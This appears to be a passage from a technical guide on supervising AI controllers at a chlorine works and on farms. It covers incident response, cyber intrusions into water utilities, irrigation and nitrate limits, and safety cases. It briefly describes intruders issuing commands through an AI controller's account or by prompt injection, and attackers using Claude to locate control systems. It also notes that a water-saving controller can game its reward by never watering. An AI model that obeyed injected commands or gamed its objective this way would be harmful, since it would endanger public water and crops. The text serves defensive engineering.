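Suppose the rerun at the example works gives 1.0 mg/L, the recorder shows that the 0.7 came from the supplier's modem, and the PLC program is missing two limits. These findings point to an intruder, but they would also fit a technician at the supplier who loaded a test program at the wrong site. The table leaves out mistakes by staff and contractors, which caused the overdoses at Spencer and Sandy. A phone call may explain the action faster than any of the tests.

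*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and other agencies, 2026) lists configuration changes without a work order and activity outside working hours among the signs of an intruder. A missing work order is a good clue if staff reliably write work orders, but activity outside working hours is a poor one at a plant where the AI controller sends setpoints all night.

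The last pair in the table is the hardest to separate, because an intruder may use the AI's own account or prompt injection, and in both cases the AI computer did send the command. Only the login records or the saved text can show that someone else was behind it. If the plant kept neither, the cause may remain unknown.

There may be more than one cause. A worn pump may explain a low dose, but it can't explain a setpoint of 0.7 mg/L, so the engineer should keep looking. Comparing sites can also help. According to the FBI and EPA, at least one organisation discovered altered PLC programs after noticing differences in the ladder logic at several of its sites.

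### Whom to tell, and when to switch the AI back on

The operator can make most notifications before finding the cause. CISA asks for the date, time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected, and a contact. The FBI and EPA also ask for the controllers' model and serial numbers and any unusual network addresses. Legal deadlines vary between jurisdictions, so the response plan should list them next to the phone numbers.

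Early reports also help the utility that makes them. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how officials in Braham, Minnesota, learned that their stopped pump was part of a coordinated attack after they contacted the state's IT teams. The supplier also needs to know. The FBI and EPA warn that plants with the same contractor may have the same weak network setup. A faulty model update could also spread through a shared contractor. If the suspicious command came through the supplier's connection, the operator should phone a number already on file instead of replying through it.

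The works can return to PLC control once staff have verified the program, changed the passwords and cut off any unexplained access. Staff should then send the PLC a test setpoint of 0.7 mg/L and check that it is rejected. A day of hand samples that match the analyser readings would be reasonable before the works runs unattended again.

The AI controller can wait much longer before resuming control, because the PLC already doses chlorine adequately and a delay loses only the savings from the AI. If the AI caused the event, the corrected model has to go through the same tests as a new model. If nobody finds the cause, the operator has to decide how long a quiet period to require. Three months in shadow mode is a sensible minimum, although by the rule of three, three months without another such command excludes only a rate of about one a month or more. The utility should make the final decision,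 since the supplier has a commercial interest in ending the wait.

### Intrusions into water systems since 2023

In November 2023, a controller at a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed a message from hackers. Operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand, Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. The station was one target in a campaign that compromised at least 75 devices in the US. FBI, CISA and other agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and in July 2026 they wrote that the group's malicious code was still turning up.

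Hammer, citing the US Treasury, reports that the January 2024 intrusion at Muleshoe, Texas, caused a water storage tank to overflow for about 30 to 45 minutes.

The attacks of summer 2026 were much broader. They affected over 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, though the state counted every system with confirmed malicious activity, whether or not service suffered (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Michigan reported nine more. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Operators lost the ability to monitor and control equipment, and the effects included flooding and low pressure.

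Braham, with about 1,700 residents, lost its well and treatment plant. An operator found the stopped pump on Monday morning, and workers restored the flow by hand within a couple of hours while the water tower supplied the town. Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, lost communications with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities managed in the same way, and that officials in the Minnesota communities it names said the water stayed safe. But CISA reports boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

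Some utilities restored water service long before anyone established the cause of the disruption. In August, Clayton County's water authority still could not say whether its PLCs were involved, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that, according to several US officials, intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely attacker in Minnesota. By 12 August, the government had not officially attributed the attack.

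These intrusions were fairly easy to notice because pumps stopped or operators were locked out. An altered program that leaves the pumps running is harder to detect, so the public record probably underrepresents such cases.

The FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers affected in the July attacks. The August warning about Siemens controllers concerns a separate threat. NSA, CISA and other agencies saw attackers scouting US installations and using AI to write their tools, but described no damage. The targeted models include safety controllers, which matters to any plant that bought its PLC and separate safety system from the same product family.

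Attackers also used commercial AI against the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates the attack to January 2026, during a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and brought in Dragos, an industrial security firm, to examine the attack on the utility.

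The attackers got into the utility's office network, where Anthropic's Claude identified a system linked to the water controls as a potentially critical target. Their attempt to reach the control system failed, and Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised it, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that current models add no new ways of attacking industrial equipment but make that equipment easier for intruders to find. Experts quoted in Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) likewise say that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs.

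In all these cases the reported threat came from outside intruders, some of whom used AI tools. None of the accounts describes a plant's own AI controller exceeding its authority. The accounts are good evidence for keeping stored water and the ability to run pumps by hand, but they don't show whether investigators could tell an AI controller's unauthorised command from an intruder's.

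## Applying the steps to irrigation and soil

A farm can follow the same steps as the chlorine works, but the limits are different because a field responds slowly. The works has only minutes to stop underdosed water, whereas an overwatered field may look healthy for weeks, and salt can build up in soil for years before the harvest drops.

Slow harm gives the farmer time to react, but limits on single commands may not prevent it. Suppose an irrigation controller may apply at most 10 mm of water a day for 120 days, and the crop needs 500 mm. The controller could apply 1,200 mm without breaking its limit. A field therefore also needs limits on totals, such as water per week and nitrogen per season.

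A few sensors also have to represent a large area. In *Prescriptive watering*, Baiardi, Francia and colleagues (2026) automated irrigation in two Italian kiwifruit orchards of 10 and 15 hectares. In each orchard, a single grid less than a metre wide, with 9 or 12 moisture sensors, represented the whole automated section. For uneven ground, they suggest installing several grids and averaging the results. But if a sandy half needs 12 mm and a clay half needs 4 mm, the average of 8 mm gives the sand too little water and the clay too much, so separate valves would be better.

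Many farms have no equivalent of a licensed waterworks operator. The person who gets the alarm may know the crop well but have little knowledge of the software, so the fallback has to be simple, such as a timer. *AgroNova* describes a sensible arrangement from a 204-day deployment in a tomato greenhouse. Fixed rules on a local device controlled the climate and kept working when the internet connection dropped, while a language model only gave advice.

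### Four decisions and their limits

| Process | What the AI decides | Main hazard | Limit that equipment can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop irrigation | When to open each valve, and for how long | Salinity; crop loss from drought | A timer that closes the valve; weekly minimum and maximum volumes at the meter |
| Fertiliser injection | Nitrogen concentration in the irrigation water | Nitrate leaching | Injector stops when the water stops, or when the season's nitrogen is used up |
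| Variable-rate spreading | Fertiliser rate at each point in the field | Leaching where the rate is too high; crop loss where it is too low | A maximum rate; no-spread zones around wells and ditches |
| Drainage control | Water level in ditches or buried pipes | Waterlogging | A float switch that starts the pump at a fixed level |

Irrigation water contains dissolved salt, and plants take up the water but leave most of the salt behind. Water with 500 mg/L of salt leaves 5 kg per hectare for every millimetre applied, or 3 tonnes in a season of 600 mm. Growers get rid of it by applying more water than the crop uses, so that the surplus carries salt down past the roots. Ignoring rain, the salt in the soil levels off when:

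salt in drainage water = salt in irrigation water ÷ share of the water that drains

If 15% of the water drains, the drainage is about 7 times as salty as the irrigation water, rising to 20 times if only 5% drains. A controller rewarded for saving water will tend to cut this drainage because it counts as waste.

Something like this may have happened on irrigated grass in Irvine, California. *Development and field evaluation of a low-cost fuzzy logic irrigation controller* summarises a three-year trial there by Singh and colleagues, in which a conventional controller used moisture sensors to apply recycled water. Soil salinity rose, as did the proportion of sodium, which damages soil structure. Recycled water is often salty, so the controller may not have caused these changes, but a controller that measures only moisture could not have detected them. The farmer can test the soil for salt twice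 a year and schedule flushing irrigations that the AI cannot cancel.

The weekly minimum prevents underwatering. *Mimir* (2026), which tests language-model agents for irrigation, points out that a controller can minimise water use by never watering, even as the crop suffers. The maximum is just as necessary because a controller cannot remove excess water. In the kiwifruit orchards, moisture returned to its target range in about 1.5 days when the soil was too dry and 3 days when it was too wet. Baiardi and colleagues also warn that when rain falls on dry soil, their controller may keep irrigating for a while because of its accumulated error.

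Fertiliser injection links the nitrogen dose to the water. At 50 mg/L of nitrogen, an irrigation of 10 mm supplies 5 kg per hectare, and every surplus millimetre adds another half kilogram. Overwatering can then wash nutrients below the roots and into groundwater, as AgroSpectrum Asia notes. The concentration in the drainage is:

nitrogen (mg/L) = 100 × nitrogen lost (kg/ha) ÷ drainage (mm)

If 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare is lost in 200 mm of drainage, the drainage water contains 20 mg/L, twice the US drinking-water limit for nitrate (10 mg/L, measured as nitrogen). A PLC can add up the nitrogen injected and stop the injector at the season's limit, regardless of the AI's commands.

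In variable-rate spreading, a machine changes the fertiliser rate as it crosses the field. If the plan is 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare but the software reads the number as pounds per acre, the machine spreads 112 kg per hectare, an error too small to see. If the farmer loads only the 1,000 kg planned for 10 hectares, the total stays within the plan, but the hopper runs out with about a hectare to go. Running out is inconvenient, but it is a better way to discover the error than finding nitrogen contamination in a well.

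When communication fails, an irrigation valve should usually close, but a drainage pump should keep responding to its float switch. Rice fields, which farmers flood on purpose, still need a fixed upper limit on water depth. *IoT-Based Precision Irrigation System Featuring Multi-Sensor Monitoring and Scheduled Automated Water-Control Gates* tested three automated treatments that started irrigation at different moisture levels but all stopped it when the standing water was 5 cm deep. Similarly, a learned controller could choose the starting moisture level while a float enforces the cut-off.

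### Where the public is exposed

A farm that injects fertiliser into pipes fed by a public main can contaminate a town's drinking water. Water can flow back from the farm if a farm pump produces more pressure than the main, or if pressure in the main drops because firefighters open a hydrant or the waterworks shuts down and its tank runs empty. If the fertiliser tank holds a nitrate solution with 100 grams of nitrogen per litre, ten litres would be enough to bring 100 cubic metres of water, an hour's output from the example works, up to the US nitrate limit.

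The most reliable protection is an air gap. The main pours into an open tank from above the highest water level, and the farm pumps from the tank. An air gap has no moving parts, and no software can override it. The alternative is a reduced-pressure backflow preventer, which has two check valves and a relief valve between them that dumps water on the ground if either check valve leaks. It needs regular testing, usually once a year.

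The injection line needs its own check valve and a valve that stays closed without power, so that the fertiliser tank cannot drain into the pipe. An interlock should also stop the injector whenever the irrigation water stops, as with the dosing pump at the chlorine works.

Nitrate that leaches from a field can take years to reach a well, so by the time a well test detects it, more is already moving toward the well. It is most dangerous to bottle-fed babies because it reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen, and boiling the water only concentrates it. Often no utility tests the water from private wells. Besides limiting nitrogen per season, the farmer can sample soil water below the roots several times a year, which gives a much earlier warning than testing the well.

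Reclaimed water is treated sewage, and sprinklers can spread any remaining germs in fine droplets. A controller that waters when electricity is cheap might spray a sports pitch during an evening match. Drip lines avoid most of the spray. Where sprinklers are necessary, a separate clock can allow them to run only while the site is closed, and a wind switch can stop them when the wind exceeds, say, 4 metres a second. The treatment works should be able to close the supply valve itself if disinfection fails. Separate, clearly marked pipes reduce the chance that a plumber connects reclaimed water to a drinking-water tap.

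### Driverless machinery

A driverless spreader can kill someone within seconds, so this hazard needs much faster protection than the others. The machine has to detect a person from further away than its stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The machine travels at 12 km/h (3.3 m/s), reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops in 4.4 metres. If wet grass halves the deceleration, it needs 7.2 metres.

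ISO 18497 is the international standard for partly automated and autonomous farm machines. Its 2024 edition has four parts, covering machine design, obstacle protection, the zones where machines work autonomously, and testing. ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of a farm machine's control system. Manufacturers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and how easily they could avoid it. The rating determines the required performance level, from a to e, and higher levels have stricter requirements for hardware, fault detection and software. A function will often need a higher level if the machine has no driver who can brake.

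Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU Machinery Regulation is law and applies from 20 January 2027, although tractors mostly come under separate vehicle rules. It requires an autonomous mobile machine either to work in a protected, enclosed area or to be able to detect people, animals and other obstacles. If the machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to receive warnings and stop it remotely.

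The regulation also covers safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These functions must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to record their safety-related decisions and to correct the machine at any time, and an independent body must assess the functions before sale. These rules protect people near the machine but do not set a fertiliser rate, so a spreader could comply with all of them and still contaminate a well.

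### Nineteen unlogged millimetres

At the chlorine works, staff can compare the chemical tank with the log to find unrecorded dosing. A soil-water balance does the same for irrigation. *Greenhouse Irrigation Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the basic form, in which soil moisture rises with irrigation and falls with evaporation, plant use and drainage. With rain and runoff added, it can be rearranged to find the unlogged water:

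unlogged water = gain in soil + evaporation and plant use + drainage + runoff − rain − logged irrigation

In an example 10-hectare field with roots 600 mm deep, soil moisture rises from 22% to 27% by volume. Rain adds 5 mm, the log records 10 mm of irrigation, and evaporation and plants use 4 mm.

gain in soil = 600 × (0.27 − 0.22) = 30 mm

explained = 5 + 10 − 4 = 11 mm

unexplained = 30 − 11 = 19 mm

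19 mm × 10 m³ × 10 hectares = 1,900 m³

That is a lot of water, but the farmer should check the measurements before concluding that the controller is at fault. One percentage point of moisture is 6 mm of water, so an error of just over three points in the measured rise would account for all of it. A sensor that always reads too high by the same amount would not cause this error, because the excess cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other.

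The sensors' position is a likelier cause. Baiardi and colleagues describe a single line of drippers that wets the soil for about 50 cm on each side. Their rows are 4.5 metres apart, so less than a quarter of the ground gets wet. If the drippers in the 10-hectare field wet a third of it, and the sensors are in that third, 10 mm averaged over the field is 30 mm at the sensors. Rain plus irrigation minus plant use is then 5 + 30 − 4 = 31 mm, almost exactly the measured gain, so no water is missing.

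Runoff and drainage from the field cannot explain the gap, because they remove water and so make it larger. If 6 mm drained below the roots, the unexplained amount rises to 25 mm. But water can enter the field unlogged, by running off a neighbour's slope, seeping from a canal or rising from the groundwater. The estimate of plant use matters less, because a 25% error changes the unexplained amount by only 1 mm.

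The water meter is the best check. The logged 10 mm should appear as 1,000 cubic metres.

| Meter reading | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 m³ | No extra water passed the meter | Sensors, seepage, runoff from higher ground |
| About 1,200 m³ | The pump delivers more than the controller requests | Pump pressure and the conversion from litres to running time |
| About 2,900 m³ | The missing water came through the pipe | Valve positions, pump hours and the network record |

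In the kiwifruit orchards, the water delivered over a season ranged from 8% below the controller's request to 20% above it. A log of requests alone would therefore have been wrong by up to 20%, even if no one had done anything improper.

If the meter reads 2,900 cubic metres, a pump that delivers 100 cubic metres an hour ran for 19 unlogged hours. The valve may have stuck open, or a worker may have opened it by hand. There is reason to suspect the AI controller only if the network record contains a command from it. The farmer also has to check the fertiliser injector, because at 50 mg of nitrogen per litre, the extra water would have carried 95 kg.

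Software may help show when the water arrived. *AI Driven Machine Learning Architecture for Scalable Irrigation Detection* (2025) describes how CropX, a farm technology company, uses machine learning to detect irrigation events in soil-moisture data. A farmer could compare those events with the log. Smaller amounts are hard to detect this way, since a moisture error of one percentage point over 10 hectares is equivalent to 600 cubic metres of water.

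### What the trials found

Learned irrigation controllers have run on real plants, though most trials were small. In *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023), a controller with a safety module watered six almond trees. In the 2025 greenhouse trial with the water-balance equation, a controller that kept learning as it ran irrigated jalapeño peppers in Mexico. *Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks* compares irrigation guided by a neural network with traditional methods in three regions. The review *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* summarises two other trials. In *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, six teams' algorithms controlled greenhouse climate and irrigation. The kiwifruit controller, included in the table for comparison, uses a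 fixed formula with a cap on each irrigation.

| Trial | Duration | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds, learned control | 15 days | Schedule based on estimated evaporation and plant use | 9.5% less water |
| Jalapeños, learned control | 8 weeks | Timer; on-off control by moisture | 36.9% less water than the timer, 31.5% less than on-off |
| Three regions, neural-network guidance | Two seasons | Traditional irrigation | 12 to 16% less water, 3.5 to 4.2% more yield |
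| Learned decision support, from the review | Three years | Not given in the review's summary | 32.7% less water, no significant yield loss |
| Learned scheduling, from the review | 56 days | Manual irrigation | 55% less water |
| Dwarf tomatoes, six algorithms | Over two months | Commercial cherry tomatoes | Higher yield, equivalent to 45 kg/m² a year |
| Kiwifruit, fixed formula | June to September, over one or two years | Farmers | 15 to 41% less water, similar fruit quality |

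The jalapeño trial is the most useful for judging learned control because it includes a simple automatic baseline. But each method had only one drip line of up to 14 plants, so a difference between the lines could look like a difference between the methods. The on-off controller kept the soil up to 5% above the moisture threshold, while the learned one aimed close to the threshold. Some of the water saving may therefore come from a drier target, which the farmer could set without AI. The paper reports comparable yield, but supports this only with plant height and dry weight without the fruit.

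The learned controller also used more water than the other two in its first two weeks, while it was still exploring. This matters little for 14 pots, but on a 10-hectare field with fertiliser in the water, two weeks of overwatering could wash a lot of nitrogen below the roots, so the controller should learn in simulation or on a small plot.

The tomato yield is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because the paper attributes it mainly to much denser planting. The three-year saving probably came partly from deliberately underwatering the crop, at 80% of its estimated need.

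The kiwifruit results make it harder to justify any learned controller. The fixed formula needed no training data and saved a similar share of water in commercial orchards. Baiardi and colleagues also compared it in simulation with a model trained to imitate farmers' irrigation decisions. The formula stayed closer to the moisture target and used less water in all 15 combinations of soil and irrigation interval. Such a model would also learn the farmers' overwatering, so a different learned controller might do better.

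*NDRL* (2025) used two learned agents to choose water and nitrogen for cotton in a crop simulator, and reports yields 4.7% above the next best method. UC Merced's *AI-Powered Irrigation System Offers Opportunities for Communications as well as Farming* (2025) announced a comparison of AI and traditional irrigation in a Californian almond orchard, due to start in spring 2026. HortiDaily's *measuring improvements in smart growing across 2025* describes a commercial greenhouse where, according to the AI's supplier, Koidra, the drainage water's salinity became steadier under AI control. But the AI controlled irrigation in both zones from September, so no zone under ordinary irrigation remained for comparison.

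The table has no results on salt build-up or nitrate below the roots, the slow harms that matter most. There also seems to be no public record of a learned irrigation controller ruining a crop or polluting a well. That is weak reassurance, because a farmer with a poor harvest may blame the weather and never examine the controller.

In April 2023, a cyberattack disabled conventional irrigation controllers in the Jordan Valley. Farmers who had disconnected theirs from remote control beforehand could keep irrigating by hand. The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers also covers food and agriculture facilities, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). A farm with a manual valve and a written watering schedule can usually manage for several days without its controller.

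## Writing the safety case for a system that affects the public

None of the tests, drills and records described so far shows by itself whether the AI controller is safe enough to dose a town's water. Someone has to combine them into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that work on the case should start with the design and continue until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

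### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shut-off relay fails less than 1 time in 100". The evidence might be a record of 300 successful tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the tested relays may be the same type as the installed one and switch the same load. Context states where the claim applies, and an assumption is something the writer accepts without proof.

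Writers sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which test results alone support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why those tests would have revealed such a risk.

Two notations are common for safety cases: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). GSN, defined in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) by the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, presents the argument as a diagram of linked shapes. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a modern framework based on CAE that also includes defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn part of the case.

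| Purpose | GSN | CAE in Assurance 2.0 | Example at the chlorine works |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what should be true | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The shut-off stops underdosed water before it reaches a customer |
| Explain the reasoning | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | At full flow, the water takes over 16 minutes to get from the analyser to the first house, and the shut-off acts within one |
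| Point to the proof | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Records of timed shut-off tests |
| Say what the writer takes for granted | Assumption (oval marked A) | Side claim | The first house is still the nearest customer |
| Record a doubt | Counter-argument | Defeater | The town has connected a new house closer to the works |

The GSN standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so writers may be tempted to label the hardest claim an assumption. At the example works, the claim that the two protections' analysers are independent should be a goal with its own evidence, because the protection calculations depend on it. The standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The British Ministry of Defence guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simplified version of GSN. A numbered list could be enough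 for a small works.

### Where the law requires a safety case

Britain requires safety cases for nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas installations and tall residential buildings. Under a related rule, any British site that holds at least 25 tonnes of chlorine gas, which can include a large waterworks, must write a safety report on major accidents. That report covers gas escaping from the site, not the chlorine dose in the water. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) says that the US Food and Drug Administration asks for safety cases from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients.

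None of the water laws described earlier requires a safety case for an AI controller. The EU AI Act will come closest, because the records it requires for high-risk systems would contain much of the same evidence, but providers won't have to connect that evidence in a single argument. SCSC points out that even standards that don't mention safety cases imply something similar, since they oblige companies to justify their safety measures.

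A water utility could choose to write a safety case before it lets an AI controller change setpoints, or when it applies to run a plant unattended. An insurer might also ask for one. A forecasting tool that cannot change anything hardly needs one. For a controller confined to setpoints between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L, ten pages and the test records might be enough.

### The case for the chlorine works

The top claim for the example works could be:

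*AI-set chlorine dosing exposes no customer to water outside the safe chlorine limits more than once in 100 years on average.*

The upper limit for the chlorine residual is 4 mg/L. The lower limit is the minimum needed at the water's current flow, temperature and pH, normally 0.6 mg/L. The context is the operating envelope, the present equipment and one tested version of the model. The figure of once in 100 years, or 0.01 events a year, is illustrative.

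Six claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the envelope covers every important way that AI dosing can go wrong | HAZOP and STPA records; a year of plant data checked against the envelope | The team thought of the important conditions | A near miss that is not in the hazard records |
| Independent protections: at most 1 unsafe command in 285 gets past both layers | Relay tests, fault injection, a check of each sample pipe | The two layers' analysers fail for different reasons | Closing one sample valve stops both analysers |
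| Learned component: the AI controller gives at most 2.8 unsafe commands a year | 13 months of bounded control without one, counting those the PLC blocked | The trial included the conditions in which the model fails | An unsafe command, even if the PLC blocked it |
| Unattended response: staff restart the works before the town runs short of water | Timed night call-outs; tank levels | The operator can reach the works | A call-out takes longer than the stored water lasts |
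| Detection: staff discover a failed protection, sensor or model before it causes harm | Relay tests, weekly hand samples, replays of known faults | The detector has at least one input that the AI controller does not use | A hand sample reveals drift that the detector missed for months |
| Change: nobody alters the model, plant or program without repeating the necessary tests | Model fingerprints, PLC program comparisons, maintenance records | Suppliers and contractors report what they change | The log contains an untested model version |

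The rate in the top claim is calculated from the claims about the protections and the learned component. This calculation omits hazards that neither layer can detect, so the claim about hazards is just as important.

The algal bloom described earlier is one of those hazards, because it raises the minimum chlorine residual and neither layer takes account of pH. Suppose such a bloom comes once in 20 years, and the AI controller chooses too low a setpoint in half of them:

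1/20 × 1/2 = 0.025 harmful events a year

This hazard alone exceeds the whole limit by two and a half times, and testing the relay more often would not reduce it. The works has to add a pH limit before it can make the top claim.

The response claim belongs in a case about chlorine because a long shutdown can empty the tank and let contaminated groundwater into the pipes. Staff with only an hour of water left may also restart the works before they know what went wrong.

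The change claim limits how long the evidence remains valid. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to justify a system that keeps learning in service, unless the plant can tolerate anything the system might do.

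### Why average accuracy is a weak foundation

A supplier's report that 99.99% of the model's setpoints are safe would not be enough to support the top claim. At about 26,000 decisions a year, the model would still issue 2.6 unsafe commands, which is 260 times the limit in the claim if nothing stopped them. As the trial statistics showed, it would take 300 years without a failure to show that the model alone meets the limit. With the two protections in place, the same model causes about 0.009 harmful events a year, just within the limit, and a 13-month trial can support the claim.

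An average also hides the conditions in which a model fails. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. The vehicle met the requirements in the developers' 1,000 random trials. A verification team then ran 500 more random trials, followed by 250 that started close to the obstacle.

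| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its destination in at least 60% of trips | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of trips | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements in the harder trials. The good result for unsafe zones is also weaker than it looks, because the requirement sets a limit for each trip and the trials report an average. The vehicle could have spent 40 steps in unsafe zones on some trips without raising the average above 20. Similarly, a water supply with an average chlorine residual of 1 mg/L over a year could have had no chlorine for an hour.

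In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) object to safety assurance that focuses on overall performance figures and ignores the people and organisations around the system. At Spencer and Sandy, for example, an accuracy figure for the dosing controls would not have covered a pump that workers left in manual mode.

Protections are a better basis for the safety case than the model, because people can inspect and test them without understanding the neural network. The model still matters because, if it issued 20 unsafe commands a year, the protections would let through 0.07 harmful events a year, seven times the limit.

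Adelard identifies three ways to justify an AI component: the plant can tolerate its failures, other equipment or people prevent them from causing harm, or the AI removes more serious risks than it adds. Limiting how far a valve can open is an example of the first, if every position within the limit is safe. But Adelard notes that even a random number generator would be safe within such limits, so the utility also has to show why the AI is better than conventional control.

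Justifying the AI controller may be difficult at the example works. If it safely lowers the average chlorine residual from 1.0 to 0.9 mg/L, it saves about 88 kilograms of chlorine a year, or 730 litres of solution. Even at a dollar a litre, the $730 saved would not pay for the tests. Evidence that the controller responds to storms earlier than the PLC would be a stronger reason to use it, because customers would share that benefit. If the utility cannot show a benefit of this kind, it should probably keep the PLC loop.

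### The York methods, AMLAS and SACE

Two methods from the University of York help engineers build a safety case as they develop the system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the machine learning component. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument and its evidence.

| AMLAS stage | What it could mean at the chlorine works |
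|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide how much of the safety depends on the model: at most 2.8 unsafe commands a year |
| Safety requirements | Turn that into something developers can test, such as raising the setpoint within 20 minutes of dirty water arriving |
| Data | Check that the data include storms, warm water and high pH |
| Learning | Record how the reward works, which models the developers tried and why they chose this one |
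| Verification | Have a separate team test the model on difficult cases |
| Deployment | Connect the model to the PLC, inject faults and log its errors |

The original method was for models that learn from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement-learning controller generates its own data by acting, so the version by Imrie and colleagues replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the controller, so they cannot tune it to pass the verification tests.

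*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), updated in July 2026, covers the whole autonomous system. Its eight stages address, in order, where the system will operate, what could go wrong there, safe operation, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification.

SACE divides the top claim in two: the system is safe in its defined operating conditions, and it remains safe when it leaves them. At the works, the operating envelope defines those conditions, and a flood that makes the water use up 2 mg/L of chlorine is outside them. The case has to show that the works detects the flood, switches to the PLC loop in time and stays safe afterwards.

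Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that tries to detect unfamiliar inputs. The works can instead use simpler limits on measured flow, pH and chlorine use. It also has a conventional system that can take over from the AI. Adelard expects that many AI projects will have no such system and will need a person to take over.

SACE covers only the period before the system enters service, so it gives no method for managing safety during operation. The works would have to build its claims about response, detection and later changes largely without it. SACE also requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" from outside the method, so the town cannot use it to decide whether one event in 100 years is acceptable.

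Neither AMLAS nor SACE seems to have a published safety case for water or utility control. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists examples on detecting wildfires from satellites, treating sepsis and braking for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out the safety case for the braking system, following an AMLAS process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for railway systems still at the concept stage.

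The closest safety-case work on a utility comes from nuclear power. In 2023, Britain's nuclear regulator helped to fund a project in which participants explored AI under its supervision, and Adelard wrote example safety cases for the project. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for a British defence laboratory, offers templates for systems with machine learning. A water utility could borrow from both, but would have no earlier water case to compare with its own.

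### Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser signed off the work without checking it properly.

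Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believe. An engineer at a waterworks could easily produce one after six months without a fault if, facing a deadline, they look for records that support each claim and stop when every claim has one. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases. Other criticisms are that writers get little guidance on building a good argument, that the method depends on the culture of regulation, and that it handles uncertainty poorly.

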